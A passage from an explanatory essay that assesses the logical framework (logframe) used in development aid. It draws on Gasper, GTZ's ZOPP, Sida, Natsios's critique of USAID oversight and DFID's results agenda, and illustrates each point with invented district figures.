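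That defence works for a quick sketch, but not for a contract or a standard of evaluation, where omissions affect what people do. If the district's logframe is part of the grant contract, a manager who learns that arithmetic is getting worse has a reason to keep quiet. Shortening the reading lesson would put a contractual target at risk, while the harm to arithmetic doesn't breach the contract. If the final evaluation's questions also come from the logframe, the evaluators may never hear about arithmetic.

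Gasper therefore accepts the logframe for planning, screening and monitoring, and perhaps for appraising small, simple projects in advance, but considers it inadequate for evaluating larger or more complex ones. The University of Warwick's *Logical Framework (Logframe)*, a guide for researchers applying for development funding, passes on similar advice from the American Evaluation Association to use the tool very cautiously in complicated situations and to add other methods, such as social network analysis, which maps who deals with whom. A donor could keep the one-page table as an overview and still ask the evaluators to test arithmetic, talk to parents and visit schools the project never reached.

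## Plans that cannot be changed: the "lock-frame"

A donor who finds that a logframe has left out something important, or that one of its links has failed, can rewrite the table, but often nobody does. Gasper uses the term "lock-frame" for a table that people fill in, lock and never update, and that then serves mainly to hold the recipient to account.

Gasper coined the term "lock-frame", but credits MacArthur and the German agency GTZ with describing the problem, and traces reports of it back to USAID's own reviews in the 1980s. Hageboeck recorded it in 1983. Solem heard from USAID's evaluation officers that people often treated logframes as "blueprints" that nobody could change once they were drawn up. Gasper heard much the same from people in various agencies in the 1990s. These reports all come from people who worked with logframes, and they don't show what share of logframes went unrevised.

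### Locked, wrong or merely firm

Suppose that by mid-2028 the invented district project has trained 600 of its 1,000 teachers and spent $480,000 of its $800,000. Early classroom visits show that only 20% of the trained teachers use the new methods. In a few schools where a trainer happened to come back and coach the teachers, 50% do. Training costs $800 a teacher and coaching costs $200, so the manager could spend the remaining $320,000 in either of these ways.

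| Use of the remaining money | Teachers trained | Share using the methods | Teachers using the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train 400 more, as planned | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Train 200 more and coach all 800 | 800 | 50% | 400 |

Coaching would double the number of teachers who use the methods, but the project would miss its output target by 200 teachers.

In 2027 the plan was just a mistake, because nobody knew how little the course would achieve by itself. It becomes a lock-frame if the people in charge learn this, or would have learned it if they had looked, and the project trains the last 400 teachers anyway. A fair test is whether they would still choose the plan, given what they now know and the harm and expense of changing it. The ministry may, for example, have promised 400 teachers a place and hired the halls. If breaking those promises would do more harm than coaching would do good,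 keeping to the plan is a sensible commitment.

Firm targets have other uses. Gasper accepts that people typically work harder with targets, that shared objectives help a group coordinate, and that they provide criteria for judging performance later. A target that changed every month would be of little use for these purposes.

An unchanged table therefore proves little by itself, since the plan may still be right or the project may have changed without anyone updating the table. USAID's 1984 review found stale assumptions, but staff may no longer have been acting on them. In that case the main harm is to the evaluation, because evaluators will judge the project against a plan that its staff have abandoned.

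### How a plan freezes

The district's manager can change the table with a pencil until a committee at the donor's headquarters approves it. After that, changing the targets requires the committee's permission.

The donor then attaches the logframe to the grant contract, as the European Commission does. A target of training 1,000 teachers becomes an obligation, and training only 800 is a breach unless both sides sign an amendment. Gasper thinks this does the most harm where trust is low. A donor who doubts the recipient wants something to enforce. Effects on teachers or pupils are hard to demonstrate, so the donor enforces inputs, activities and outputs, which are also often easier for the two sides to agree on. But these are the parts of the plan that a project most needs to adjust as its staff learn.

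The budget also has lines for trainers, manuals and halls but none for coaches, so the manager cannot pay a coach even if everyone agrees that coaching works better. Aid programmes still face this problem. An official interviewed for *Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives* (2025) complained that the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has "very strict budget lines" that prevent programmes in conflict zones from adapting to events.

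Asking for a change is also a lot of work. Gasper cites accounts from GTZ projects in which staff avoided requesting new approvals from higher levels and facing new appraisal missions, in which visitors re-examine a plan. This work is required however small the change, so it discourages small improvements most. If each request costs $30,000 in time and delay, a manager will pass up an improvement worth $20,000, and may pass up nine more like it. Combining all ten in one request would be worthwhile, but it would delay the early ones.

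In the same accounts, people feared that changing the plan would look like admitting an error, and they felt tied to their partners. The district's manager would have to tell superiors that the plan they signed was mistaken, and tell the ministry that 200 teachers would not get the course it announced.

A plan can stay fixed in this way even when nobody believes in it. The manager, the ministry and the donor's local officer may all privately prefer coaching. *The 'Lock' Frame* (2019), a blog post by a specialist in monitoring aid projects, calls the logframe a good tool but criticises the "overly bureaucratic processes to change anything" in it. By the mid-1990s software had made the matrix itself easier to revise, but the approvals, the contract and the fear still made changes difficult.

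### GTZ and ZOPP

The best-documented case is GTZ's, partly because so much of the criticism came from inside the agency. Nakabayashi (2000), in *The Japanese Version of Project Cycle Management*, writes that GTZ tried the logframe in 1980-81 before developing ZOPP, its workshop method. Nagel, in *Zielorientierte Projektplanung (ZOPP) in regionaler Entwicklungsplanung*, a study of planning in a Chinese county, writes that GTZ imposed ZOPP on all its development projects as a binding management pattern. Nagel also saw strong participation by the intended beneficiaries as the essence of the method.

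In theory, ZOPP should have helped keep plans open. It began with a "participation analysis", in which planners identified the groups with a stake in the problem and their points of view. They drew the problem tree only after this analysis, and later workshops reviewed the plan and filled in its details.

In the mid-1990s GTZ staff and others published accounts of how ZOPP had worked in practice, which Gasper brings together. Many said it often improved planning, with clearer objectives and more openness. But planners frequently skipped the participation analysis or ignored its results. The problem trees were simplistic and took little account of history. The workshops became a ritual that nearly always lacked broad participation, and for a long time the vital first one involved only GTZ's headquarters. The resulting matrices were oversimplified, and GTZ's own 1996 guidelines acknowledged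 that people had seen them as a "rigid directive".

People also tended to stop using the method when the donor's money and foreign staff left. ZOPP was so complicated that even the foreign staff often had to bring in a specialist moderator. This probably helped to freeze plans, since a project that needs an outside expert to redo its analysis will not redo it often.

ZOPP's record suggests that consulting people at the start does not keep a plan open to change later. It may even make revision harder, because if forty people have spent a week agreeing on a core problem, a manager who wants to change it has to call them back or overrule them.

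GTZ downgraded ZOPP in 1996-97 and relaunched it as one part of project cycle management, an approach that links planning, implementation and evaluation. The agency lifted its rules on ZOPP procedure and told staff to use the method selectively, as one tool among many. Nakabayashi dates the more flexible version slightly earlier, to 1995.

GTZ's reforms came late and were incomplete, according to *Lehren aus 15 Jahren ZOPP* (1998), a German journal article whose title means "Lessons from 15 years of ZOPP". GTZ at first held rigidly to the method even after its weaknesses were clear. Even after the reforms, it chose a project's sector and partner organisation too early, which the article considers a decisive flaw. Suppose many children in the district turn out to read badly because they need glasses. If the donor chose an education project run by the ministry's training department before the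 planners drew up their matrix, that decision locks them in. They can revise the matrix as often as they like and still be unable to pay for eye tests.

These accounts are good evidence of how the rigidity arose, because GTZ's staff had little to gain from making it up. They are weaker evidence of the harm it did, because they don't compare projects that revised their plans with similar projects that didn't.

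### Two papers on water projects in Central Asia

In *Sleeping with the enemy*, Yamaswari, Kazbekov and colleagues (2015) found several of the same obstacles in a water management project in Central Asia. The inflexible budget limited the project's ability to adapt, and the link between the logframe and the contract also caused problems. They conclude that rigid planning may constrain a project, and they recommend adjustable budgets and building learning into the work.

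They also examined the use of baseline studies, which measure conditions before a project starts, to make its assumptions more accurate. Accuracy at the start matters more when the budget cannot change, because the project cannot correct mistakes later. They worried about risks inside the project too. A logframe's assumptions column covers only outside conditions, so the standard table has no cell for a quarrel between the district's trainers and the ministry's staff, or for the manager's resignation.

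With a single project it is hard to know whether a looser budget would have led to a better result. Two of the same researchers also worked on a paper that suggests the opposite problem. In *Project owners*, Kazbekov, Wegerich and colleagues (2015) examined a Central Asian project that introduced devices to regulate and measure water flow for water users' associations. The people and organisations inside the project changed, their interests differed, and the project had no proper system for retaining knowledge. As a result, its objectives shifted, and implementation failed. The plan was too easy to change, or at least it changed for bad reasons. A new manager can rewrite a logframe to suit different priorities without having learned anything from the project.

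### The failing contractor

The harder problem for critics of the lock-frame is that a contractor may want to change the plan to escape blame. Suppose the district's contractor has trained only 600 teachers because its courses were badly run and teachers walked out. It too asks the donor to lower the target to 800, saying it wants to put more effort into coaching. Its letter may look just like the one from the manager who found that coaching works. A donor who approves every such request has no check on bad work, because any contractor can meet a target it sets after seeing its own results.

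Invented figures show what is at stake. Of 100 contractors, 30 have learned something that justifies a change, and approving each of these changes would do $100,000 worth of good. Another 20 are failing and want easier targets, and each one that the donor excuses costs $150,000 in work that it would otherwise have delivered. If the donor refuses everyone, nothing is gained or lost. If it approves everyone, the $3 million gained from the good changes exactly cancels the $3 million lost on the bad ones. Now suppose the donor pays $10,000 to check each of the 50 requests, and the checks approve all the good ones but only five of the bad. The net gain is

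$3,000,000 − $750,000 − $500,000 = $1,750,000.

In this example, a locked plan and a freely revisable one do equally well, and both do much worse than a plan that contractors can change by producing evidence. Free revision would probably do worse than it does here, because contractors who know they can lower a target later have less reason to work towards it now.

The evidence can be simple. The honest manager can point to classroom visits that found 20% of teachers using the methods without coaching and 50% with it. It also helps to ask which level of the table the change affects. The honest manager wants to train fewer teachers so that more of them will use the methods, while the failing contractor can't offer such a gain. This question can't settle every case, because sometimes the purpose itself turns out to be a mistake.

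*Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives* describes the same trade-off in current health aid. Donors have often designed these initiatives mainly to minimise the risk of misspent money. The study argues that this risk is not necessarily more important than the risk that a programme achieves nothing or does harm, and that programmes may need more flexibility to be more effective, even if more money is misspent.

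How flexible a plan should be depends on the work. Gasper notes that planners can specify a project to build houses more fully than one to strengthen communities, where they know less in advance and cases vary more. Research, including alignment research, is usually closer to the community project.

### Ranges, milestones and scheduled revision

Reformers have proposed several ways to loosen a plan without giving up control of it. In 1996 Uwe Kievelitz, writing in a GTZ collection, suggested that donors and recipients agree on general objectives and "target corridors" instead of exact targets. With a corridor of 750 to 1,000 teachers, the district's manager could switch to coaching without asking anyone. However, a weak contractor may treat 750 as the target.

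In the 1990s some social planners at Britain's aid ministry preferred process milestones, such as holding a consultation or reaching an agreement, to output targets. Process milestones leave the content of the work open, though a contractor can satisfy some of them just by holding a meeting. In the same GTZ collection, D. Gagel contrasted two kinds of indicator from real projects. One counted the person-days of accounting courses that craftspeople had used, which pushed staff to keep offering accounting courses. The other was the 60% target for craftspeople's own proposals, which a project can meet even if it completely changes what it offers.

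GTZ went further and considered a "minimum planning framework" that would fix only the strategic goals and a ceiling on inputs, and leave the rest to joint learning during the project. The donor would still control the total cost, but would judge the contractor mainly on the wider benefits, where outside events make it hardest to tell what the project achieved.

When Gasper reviewed the newer versions of the logframe in 2000, there was little evidence that they worked. Most of what supporters had written described good intentions or model cases in favourable conditions, and each earlier version had needed a dozen years or more before anyone could judge it. Gasper expected the new ones to fall short of their promises too. Nakabayashi, also writing in 2000, thought the real achievements of the move towards participation and learning were still in question. Dan Honig's later evidence on staff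 discretion is relevant to whether field staff use such freedom well, but it does not test corridors or milestones.

Scheduled revision is the most modest proposal, and Britain's annual reviews come close to it. A fixed date should reduce the fear of admitting error, because every manager has to reconsider the plan in the same month. The conflict of interest remains, because repeatedly missing output targets still leads to formal improvement measures in Britain. Managers therefore have a reason to ask for lower targets, and officials have a reason to suspect the request. Keeping the old figure next to the new one would help both. If the district's table reads "1,000 teachers, cut to 800 in July 2028 to pay for coaches", a reviewer can use the June 2029 classroom visits to judge whether the coaches were worth the cut.

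## Is the tool at fault, or its use?

Many defenders of logframes agree that agencies fill them in too late and rarely revise them, but they blame the users. Solem's review of USAID's experience found many weak links, yet Solem still held that the tool "itself is good" and that its problems came from "misapplication by its users". Hubbard's 2001 journal comment, *Shooting the Messenger*, has "logframe abuse" in its subtitle. Bakewell and Garbutt heard this defence so often that they called it a "common chorus".

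Defenders of the logframe argue that its failures come from careless use, as when staff fill in boxes at the last minute, or from coercive use, as when a donor dictates the table and then enforces it. They say a logframe helps when people use it carefully, so agencies should keep it and improve how people use it, usually through training.

Some evidence supports the claim that careful use helps. Bakewell and Garbutt describe a grant-making charity that gets only a minority of its money from donors and uses the approach for all its own projects. At another charity, staff signed up for training because they liked the approach as a "thinking tool", although they still disliked the matrix.

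It is harder to blame users for all the failures. Rick Davies, who edits a website on monitoring and evaluation, lists many mistakes users make, such as writing unreadable sentences and statements with no people in them ("Rice productivity increased"). But he also lists things that a logframe cannot do well "even in the best of hands". A logframe cannot easily show a project that develops differently at each site, or outputs that feed into one another. In the invented district, the manual may be useless to a teacher who has not taken the course, and the effects of the course may soon fade without the manual. A careful planner can list both as outputs, but the table has no place for the connection between them. Davies thinks a network diagram could show it, though such diagrams are generally too complex to replace a logframe.

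MacArthur, a fairly sympathetic reviewer, points out that no logframe is neutral, because what counts as an assumption depends on whose plan it is. In its 1980 guide, Canada's aid agency listed only its own resources as inputs and put the host country's contribution among the assumptions. If the district's education ministry wrote the table, it might list the donor's money as an assumption instead. Careful drafting doesn't remove this problem, since somebody has to decide whose project it is.

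### Judging a tool by its normal use

Gasper (2000), in *Evaluating the 'logical framework approach' towards learning-oriented development evaluation*, asks whether to judge a method by its best, normal or worst practice, and what to make of a method whose defenders regularly have to say that people must use it intelligently. The longer study from the same year answers, in effect, that the skill and care a logframe demands are part of the tool. An agency that adopts the logframe therefore has to ask whether its ordinary staff will meet those demands. Doctors similarly count contraceptive failures in typical use as well as in perfect use.

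Invented figures show why the defence can fail even if careless users cause all the harm. Suppose an agency requires logframes for 100 projects. Careful use improves a project by $50,000, while careless use does $20,000 of damage through wasted time and frozen plans. If 20 projects use the logframe carefully, the net result is

20 × $50,000 − 80 × $20,000 = −$600,000.

Now suppose that training costs $10,000 a project and doubles the number of careful projects to 40. The benefits rise to $2 million, the damage falls to $1.2 million and the training costs $1 million, leaving a loss of $200,000. The training was worth buying, but the agency would have done better without logframes, and better still by letting only the original 20 careful teams use them, for a gain of $1 million. With other figures, the requirement could produce a net gain. In this example, it breaks even without training if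 about 29 projects in 100 use the logframe carefully.

Much therefore depends on whether the logframe has to be compulsory. Cracknell and Rednall doubted that a voluntary method would last, but a requirement makes the 80 careless teams use it too. Making the logframe optional avoids that, though the teams with the worst plans might be the ones that decline to use it.

If the district's manager knows how to test assumptions and has time to do it, other managers' careless use of the logframe is no reason to give it up. How managers normally use it matters much more to an agency deciding what to require of everyone.

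### Four hypotheses

Gasper drew four hypotheses from the records of USAID and GTZ. First, the logframe is a simplistic structure. Second, in complex situations, people often need considerable skill to get a helpful approximation out of it. Third, its assumptions are sometimes too unrealistic for even a rough approximation, so skilled users also have to know when to supplement or replace it. Fourth, there are often strong pressures to use it in a compulsory, standardised, rigid and "top-down" way.

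If these critiques are right, the tool's faults can't be fully separated from its users' faults. A simple format appeals most to officials who oversee many projects and have little time to visit them. These officials are also badly placed to notice whether anybody thought about the contents, so the logframe's simplicity makes careless use more likely.

Gasper is also suspicious of training as a remedy, calling it an "escape hatch". If every failure shows only that people need more training, no failure can count against the tool. Gasper suggests treating the introduction of logframes as a project that assumes staff will have the time and skills, the organisation will be committed, and somebody will want careful analysis. The last of these may be a killer assumption, because teaching the district's planners to find weak links won't make a donor in a hurry to spend its budget want to hear about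 them.

According to Gasper, whether logframes are bad depends on how well people think without them, how much projects differ from one another, and how rigidly people will apply the table. Gasper's journal article recommends using logframes with care and sometimes not at all.

### What charities reported

Bakewell and Garbutt's review for Sida gives the most direct account of how charities saw the logframe in 2005, but it was a small study. They circulated a questionnaire, received replies from 18 organisations, and interviewed some respondents and a few others by telephone. They promised anonymity so that people would speak freely. They list 19 organisations consulted, 17 of them based in Europe or Canada. Armstrong calls the findings "indicative", which seems right.

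In Bakewell and Garbutt's summary, donors insist on the logframe and charities use it "under sufferance", while many people on both sides think it "the best of a bad bunch". They call this summary simplistic. An organisation that helps local charities prepare logframes said its clients never used them voluntarily, but other charities had adopted the approach and found it useful. Bakewell and Garbutt suspected that attitudes depended more on people's jobs than on the kind of organisation they worked for. A charity's manager might welcome logframes from local partners but resent having to write one for a donor.

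Donors said that training was working, because the larger charities could now produce "good" logframes. They attributed the smaller charities' difficulties to a lack of capacity. But a good logframe is only an output of the training, and doesn't show that the projects got better.

Two of the cases are hard to reconcile with the defence that the tool is sound but badly used. In one, a charity sent its Latin American partners a spreadsheet with a complex set of indicators and asked them to choose the ones they contributed to. Some partners guessed correctly that the charity could never manage all the information, and hired consultants to fill in the forms. Training would have done little to help, because these partners understood the system quite well.

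The other case comes from Central America, where a logframe included a new building to expand a business with social aims. The business turned out to be losing money, but the local partner still felt bound to put up the building and only later begged the charity for permission to postpone it. The charity explained that thorough joint planning had made its partners ashamed to depart from the plan. By most standards the logframe was used carefully, but as with ZOPP, the care seems to have made the plan harder to change.

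The "best of a bad bunch" defence also depends on the alternatives. In 2005 Bakewell and Garbutt found only one that broke clearly with managing by planned results, a system the charity ActionAid had adopted in 2000. It combined a minimum set of plans and reports with yearly reviews in which poor people and local partners were meant to take part. Bakewell and Garbutt could not tell whether it would last or work elsewhere. They also sketched their own alternative, in which the parties agree on a goal and a first step, then review what happened before choosing the next step. Donors would penalise failure to learn rather than departures from the plan.

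They presented this as an untried idea. Defenders of the logframe can fairly object to comparing its normal use with the ideal use of something new. If money depended on showing that a charity had learned, some charities would probably write convincing accounts whether or not they had learned anything. It would be fairer to compare the normal use of each method, but in 2005 there was very little evidence about the normal use of the alternatives.

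### The surveys of project managers

The largest study in the logframe's favour is *The adoption of the logical framework in international development projects* (Golini, Landoni and Kalchschmidt, 2018), which collected almost 500 questionnaires from project managers at charities around the world. Logframes were common, especially in large projects and "soft" ones, which usually involve work with people rather than construction. Projects whose managers used the logframe in their various phases had significantly better impact. *Adoption of project management practices* (Golini, Kalchschmidt and Landoni, 2015) also surveyed almost 500 managers, probably the same ones, and linked the use of project management tools in general to short-term and long-term success.

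For *More efficient project execution and evaluation with Logical Framework* (2017), Golini, Corti and Landoni surveyed 109 managers at Italian charities. The managers thought the logframe and related methods were hard to use but improved their projects' impact. Those who knew the methods better also used them more. Golini, Corti and Landoni take this as a sign that training matters, but it could equally mean that people learn a method by using it.

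In the 2018 study, "significantly" means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the link, not that the logframe makes a large difference. The study says that the logframe "contributes" to impact, but this kind of survey cannot establish that, because managers and their organisations influence both how they use the logframe and how well the project goes.

Suppose 100 projects are well run, 100 are badly run, and the logframe has no effect. Of the well-run projects, 80% use it throughout and 70% succeed. Of the badly run ones, 20% use it throughout and 30% succeed.

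| | Well run | Badly run | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the logframe throughout | 80 | 20 | 56 + 6 = 62 | 62% |
| Do not | 20 | 80 | 14 + 24 = 38 | 38% |

The users do 24 percentage points better because good managers are more likely to be among them. Researchers can adjust for measured factors such as a project's size, but a manager's competence is hard to measure.

Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a manager may keep using the logframe if the project is going to plan and stop using it if the project goes wrong. The managers were also judging their own work, and someone who thinks well of a project may rate both its methods and its results highly. A manager who has followed the logframe closely may also judge success by its targets, in which case the manager in the invented district would report better reading and overlook the arithmetic.

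The surveys still provide weak evidence against the harshest critics. If logframes regularly ruined projects in ways that managers noticed, the managers who used them most would probably not report better results. The surveys give less support to a general requirement to use logframes, because the 2018 result concerns people who used the logframe in several phases of a project. Bakewell and Garbutt found that most organisations used it explicitly only for planning, and the Italian study notes that charities may use such tools briefly to satisfy a funder and then abandon them. The result is therefore consistent with the claim that careful use helps, but we can infer much less from it about normal use.

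An agency could get better evidence by introducing logframes first in half of its country programmes, chosen at random, and having outsiders measure the results in both halves. In 1999 Gasper observed that the approach had spread enormously but "has had little systematic evaluation itself".

### Sida and the question of power

In *'Logical frameworks', a critical assessment*, Gasper (1997) calls the logframe a "good servant, bad master" and then asks whose servant it is. Perhaps most of the damage comes from funders' power over the people they fund, and any other form would have done as much harm. Sida's adoption of the logframe offers a rough test of this, because Sida had that power before it used the full logframe table.

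Sida had a reputation as the most flexible and patient of donors. For years it ranked its projects' objectives by level but did not use numerical indicators and targets, because it preferred exploratory work that built up institutions. According to Gasper, it adopted the full method in 1993, and it described itself as "last in the line of donors" to do so.

Gasper quotes a 1996 follow-up for Sida by B. Rylander and L. Bergström on the use of logframes in Zambia and Zimbabwe. They found that Sida had ignored other donors' experience and had not tried to fit the method to its partners' own systems. In some cases the change had "seriously disrupted" cooperation. Sida also demanded logframes from its partners without using them for its own internal operations, and one person asked whether it was right "to demand that others do something one cannot do oneself".

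Sida funded projects before and after 1993, so its power alone doesn't explain why cooperation got worse. The logframe alone doesn't explain it either, since some charities chose to use one and liked it. The two probably interact, much as the Jamaican project's effect depended on officials' commitment. A funder that requires no form has fewer details to enforce, and people can easily adapt or ignore a form that nobody enforces. GTZ's experience with its own compulsory method also suggests that the two interact.

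The test is weakened because Sida also introduced the method in a rush. Defenders can say that a slower start, with training for Sida's own staff first, would have avoided the trouble. The follow-up cannot rule this out, because it had no comparison with a country where Sida went slowly. But if even the most flexible donor rushed the logframe, careful adoption is probably not the norm.

Later events complicate the explanation based on donors' power. By 2005 Sida's requirements for Swedish charities were quite relaxed. Yet one of these charities admitted to Bakewell and Garbutt that it still insisted on logframes from its own partners, because it saw no other way to manage its grants. Other charities complained about their donors' demands but were reluctant to pass on whatever freedom those donors gave them. So a donor that relaxes its rules cannot assume that local organisations will notice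 any difference. It may have to make flexibility for local partners a condition of the grant, and help the charity in the middle find another way to manage its grants. Donors can do this only to a limited extent, because auditors and legislatures expect them to account for the money.

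## Reporting to overseers and the politics of evidence

Andrew Natsios, who ran USAID for nearly five years until January 2006, came to believe that the agency's overseers were steering it away from its most valuable work. Natsios (2010), in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development*, makes an argument that comes down to three steps:

1. Overseers demand results that an agency can count, and they want them soon.
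2. The programmes that are easiest to measure do the least to transform a country, and those that transform it most are the hardest to measure.
3. Oversight therefore pushes money and staff time towards less valuable work.

Natsios uses "transforming a country" to mean building local institutions that keep working after the aid stops, and persuading governments to change their policies. This work is slower and less certain than delivering goods and services such as food and vaccinations, which USAID also did. A charity with USAID money can vaccinate children more or less by itself, but a health ministry will learn to do it only if its leaders cooperate.

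### The counter-bureaucracy

Natsios took the term "counter-bureaucracy" from the political scientist William Gormley, who used it for agencies whose main job is to monitor, criticise and improve other agencies. Several such agencies oversaw USAID. The Office of Inspector General audited its accounts and programmes. The Office of Management and Budget rated its programmes for the president, and the Government Accountability Office examined them for Congress, whose committees also asked for reports. From 2006 a State Department office set standard indicators for aid programmes. Two special inspectors general monitored spending in Iraq and Afghanistan.

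Natsios accepts that somebody has to audit the accounts and investigate theft, but he objects to the incentives that oversight creates. USAID faced stiff penalties for breaking a reporting rule, but none if its staff never discussed reform with local officials. Overseers also judged programmes by how fast they spent money. At monthly meetings about Iraq and Afghanistan, White House staff asked each agency for its rate of spending, which gave USAID a reason to use large contractors instead of local partners, who take longer.

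The underlying belief is that counting everything in a government programme will lead to better policy and management. Natsios calls this "obsessive measurement disorder". In the blog post *Are we suffering from obsessive measurement disorder?*, the evaluator Pasanen (2019) compares measuring to washing hands, a good habit until it takes over a person's life. Pasanen considers measurement obsessive when it squeezes out the work itself, but also credits the pressure for results with reducing the number of evaluations that claimed sweeping success from flimsy data.

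Natsios's figures on the reporting load cover more than measurement. Ken Schofield, a former head of USAID's office in the Philippines, told Natsios that reporting and budgeting dominated almost eight months of every year in the field. Two of those months went to reviewing past performance, about four to budgets and plans, and two to signing contracts and grants. An agency that measured nothing would still have to do much of this work. But the number of indicators was also growing. The State Department's office began with 400 standard indicators and had 1,100 by 2010.

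All this reporting did not win USAID much trust. In the 1990s the State Department was trying to absorb USAID, so USAID's leaders were stricter than other agencies in applying a new law on measuring results. Researchers at George Mason University then ranked USAID first among 24 federal agencies for complying with the law, but critics kept saying that it could not show results.

The clearest example of the harm comes from Afghanistan, where the Defense Department wanted to judge the education programme by the number of school buildings. The US military built schools quickly without arranging for teachers or textbooks, and the education ministry often left them without staff. USAID took longer because it consulted communities, got the ministry's approval for each site and used Afghan builders. Its officers wanted to count the children in school, the share who were girls, the textbooks, and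 the trained teachers who were paid and came to work. Natsios admits that even these measures would not capture whether children were learning. But they are also counts, so the case is evidence against a bad indicator more than against counting.

### Did the money move?

According to Natsios, health programmes grew from about 6% of the US foreign aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. Programmes for the rule of law and good governance received 8% in 2009, or 4% excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. Natsios thinks measurement is one reason for the gap, because a health programme can report falling death rates while a programme to improve courts may have nothing to report for years.

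But Natsios also mentions other reasons for the growth in health spending. No lobby opposes fighting disease, whereas better courts threaten powerful people in the countries that receive aid. Health spending could also grow without cuts elsewhere. Natsios says foreign aid rose by 150% under President George W. Bush. If it rose that much between 1995 and 2008, spending on everything except health grew by about 86%, even though its share of aid fell from 94% to 70%.

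Scholarships are better evidence because their number fell. In the 1980s, USAID granted 17,000 to 18,000 scholarships to people from governments and civil society in poor countries, and its officers repeatedly told Natsios that these were its most successful kind of programme. By 2010 it awarded fewer than 1,000 a year. Even if the earlier figure is a total for the decade, annual awards fell by at least two-fifths. Natsios blames overseers who demanded outcome measures that USAID could not quickly produce for scholarships.

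Cate Rogers, an Australian aid official who summarised the essay in Devpolicy's *USAID* (2010), saw a case of "goal displacement", the sociologist Robert Merton's term for formal goals becoming more important than an organisation's real purpose. In the discussion below the post, Rogers added that USAID's own failures in setting targets and measuring results had helped the overseers gain influence. Natsios says little about this, but it matters for the remedy, because an agency that gets rid of its overseers may return to the failures that helped them gain influence.

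### Are measurable programmes less important?

The second step of Natsios's argument is too strong. Health workers fighting smallpox could measure their progress by counting cases, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Few aid programmes have done more good than smallpox eradication, and no ministry has to keep working for the benefit to last.

HIV treatment is a closer case. The American HIV programme, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), began in 2003 with a plan to spend $15 billion in five years. By 2010 about 2.5 million people were reportedly taking the drugs it supplied. Natsios calls PEPFAR a disaster relief programme in disguise, and a great success as one, but points out that patients need the drugs for life and that in its first five years PEPFAR built few local institutions outside South Africa. One of its indicators was also flawed, because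 it counted everyone who came to a clinic for the drugs, including the many who never returned. These faults are serious, but people kept alive by the drugs can work and raise their children for decades, so it would be odd to call this lesser work.

Natsios could reply that neither programme was transformational, because the word means building institutions and changing policies. That definition makes the second step easier to defend, but the conclusion no longer follows. If "transformational" only describes a type of work, moving money from it to other work is bad only when the other work does less good, and saving 2.5 million lives may well do more.

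Two of Natsios's own examples also show that people can measure the results of building institutions if they wait. When USAID helped set up a chain of health clinics across Afghanistan, its staff predicted that results would take at least six or seven years. By 2008 deaths among children under five had fallen by 26%, though other things may have contributed. The other example, a study of USAID's work on democracy from 1985 to 2005, found that an extra $10 million of this aid was associated with a quarter-point rise on a widely used index of democracy, with some of the effect arriving in later years.

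A weaker claim still holds. If two programmes do equal good, the one whose benefits come later, depend on other people's decisions or are hard to separate from other causes will look worse in an annual report, so overseers who set budgets by these reports will give it too little. This can be true even if many easily measured programmes are excellent.

The invented district's choice between foreign trainers and the ministry's own staff is an example. Suppose the foreign trainers can train 1,000 teachers by December 2028. For the same money, the ministry's staff would train only 200 by then but, if the ministry keeps the course going, another 200 a year for ten years, or 2,200 in all. A report in December 2028 would show 1,000 against 200. Which choice is better depends on the chance that the ministry carries on. If it is 60%, the ministry's course can expect to train

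200 + 0.6 × 2,000 = 1,400

teachers, which beats the foreign trainers. If the chance is 30%, the figure is 800 and the foreign trainers are better. The two are equal at 40%. Counting teachers in 2028 cannot tell an overseer whether the ministry's chance is above or below that, so the overseer may choose correctly, but only by luck.

Natsios would keep measurement but exempt scholarships, think tanks and similar programmes from short-term numerical indicators. He proposes that evaluators judge efforts to build institutions by interviewing the intended beneficiaries in several countries. USAID once had a centre that did this. Its evaluators asked hundreds of farmers in Asia about the agricultural advisers USAID had supported, and most said the advisers were no use, so USAID ended the programme. The agency closed the centre at about the time the 400 indicators were introduced. Natsios also wants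 funding to develop better indicators, noting that health has good ones partly because Congress paid for them.

### The results agenda in Britain

In Britain, much of the pressure came from ministers. The Department for International Development (DFID) was the country's aid ministry from 1997 to 2020. Valters and Whitty (2017) interviewed more than 60 people, including former ministers and senior officials, for *The politics of the results agenda in DFID*. They use "results agenda" to mean a political programme that ties aid to fixed targets, and they date DFID's explicit push for it from 2007.

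Until then DFID had mostly spoken of contributing to goals it shared with other governments. After the financial crash of 2008 its budget kept growing while public support for aid declined, and from 2010 many other ministries faced large cuts. DFID's leaders felt they lacked evidence to defend the spending. They changed the logframe so that reviewers asked whether a project had delivered its outputs and met its targets, instead of whether it was on track to reach its purpose. Under Andrew Mitchell, who became the minister in 2010, DFID's country offices had to bid for money by stating the results they thought they could achieve. This kind of bidding favours offices that make optimistic estimates, at least until someone checks the results.

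Valters and Whitty think the results agenda was politically understandable and made DFID focus more on what it could achieve. They also think it directed attention to projects' short-term results and put British taxpayers ahead of poor people abroad. Britain's official aid watchdog reached a similar view in a critique that drew on 44 of its earlier reports, according to Devex's *3 big problems with how we think about results and development*. The watchdog found that DFID knew better than ever when and where it was spending money, but that the emphasis on results favoured short-term economy over lasting impact.

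### Who decides what counts as a result

Natsios mostly complains that overseers count the wrong things. Rosalind Eyben, a researcher at the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, and several colleagues argued instead that power determines what counts as a result or as evidence. They also argued that the forms people fill in then affect how they work and even what they think aid is for.

In *The Politics of Results and Struggles over Value and Meaning*, Eyben (2015) recalls a funder asking Eyben's research programme to revise its logframe and state how many policies it would influence or help to create. The programme had just published a paper describing policy as a process of constant argument, which can't be counted like sheets of paper. Eyben explained this to the official in charge, but was told to complete the logframe according to the guidance, and so invented a number. If other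 researchers did the same, the funder could add up their answers and report a meaningless total.

Eyben describes two kinds of power, one more visible than the other. The visible kind is exercised when a particular minister or donor controls the definition of a result. For example, the United Kingdom, the largest contributor to an international education fund, pushed with its allies for the fund to pay governments according to measured results. The case of Eyben's number mainly involves the less visible kind. The official who insisted on the number was only following instructions, and many of the funder's staff already knew that the form distorted the work, but nobody in particular seemed able to change it. Board members of the education fund were in a similar position, because it is hard to speak against "results" even when one doubts the scheme.

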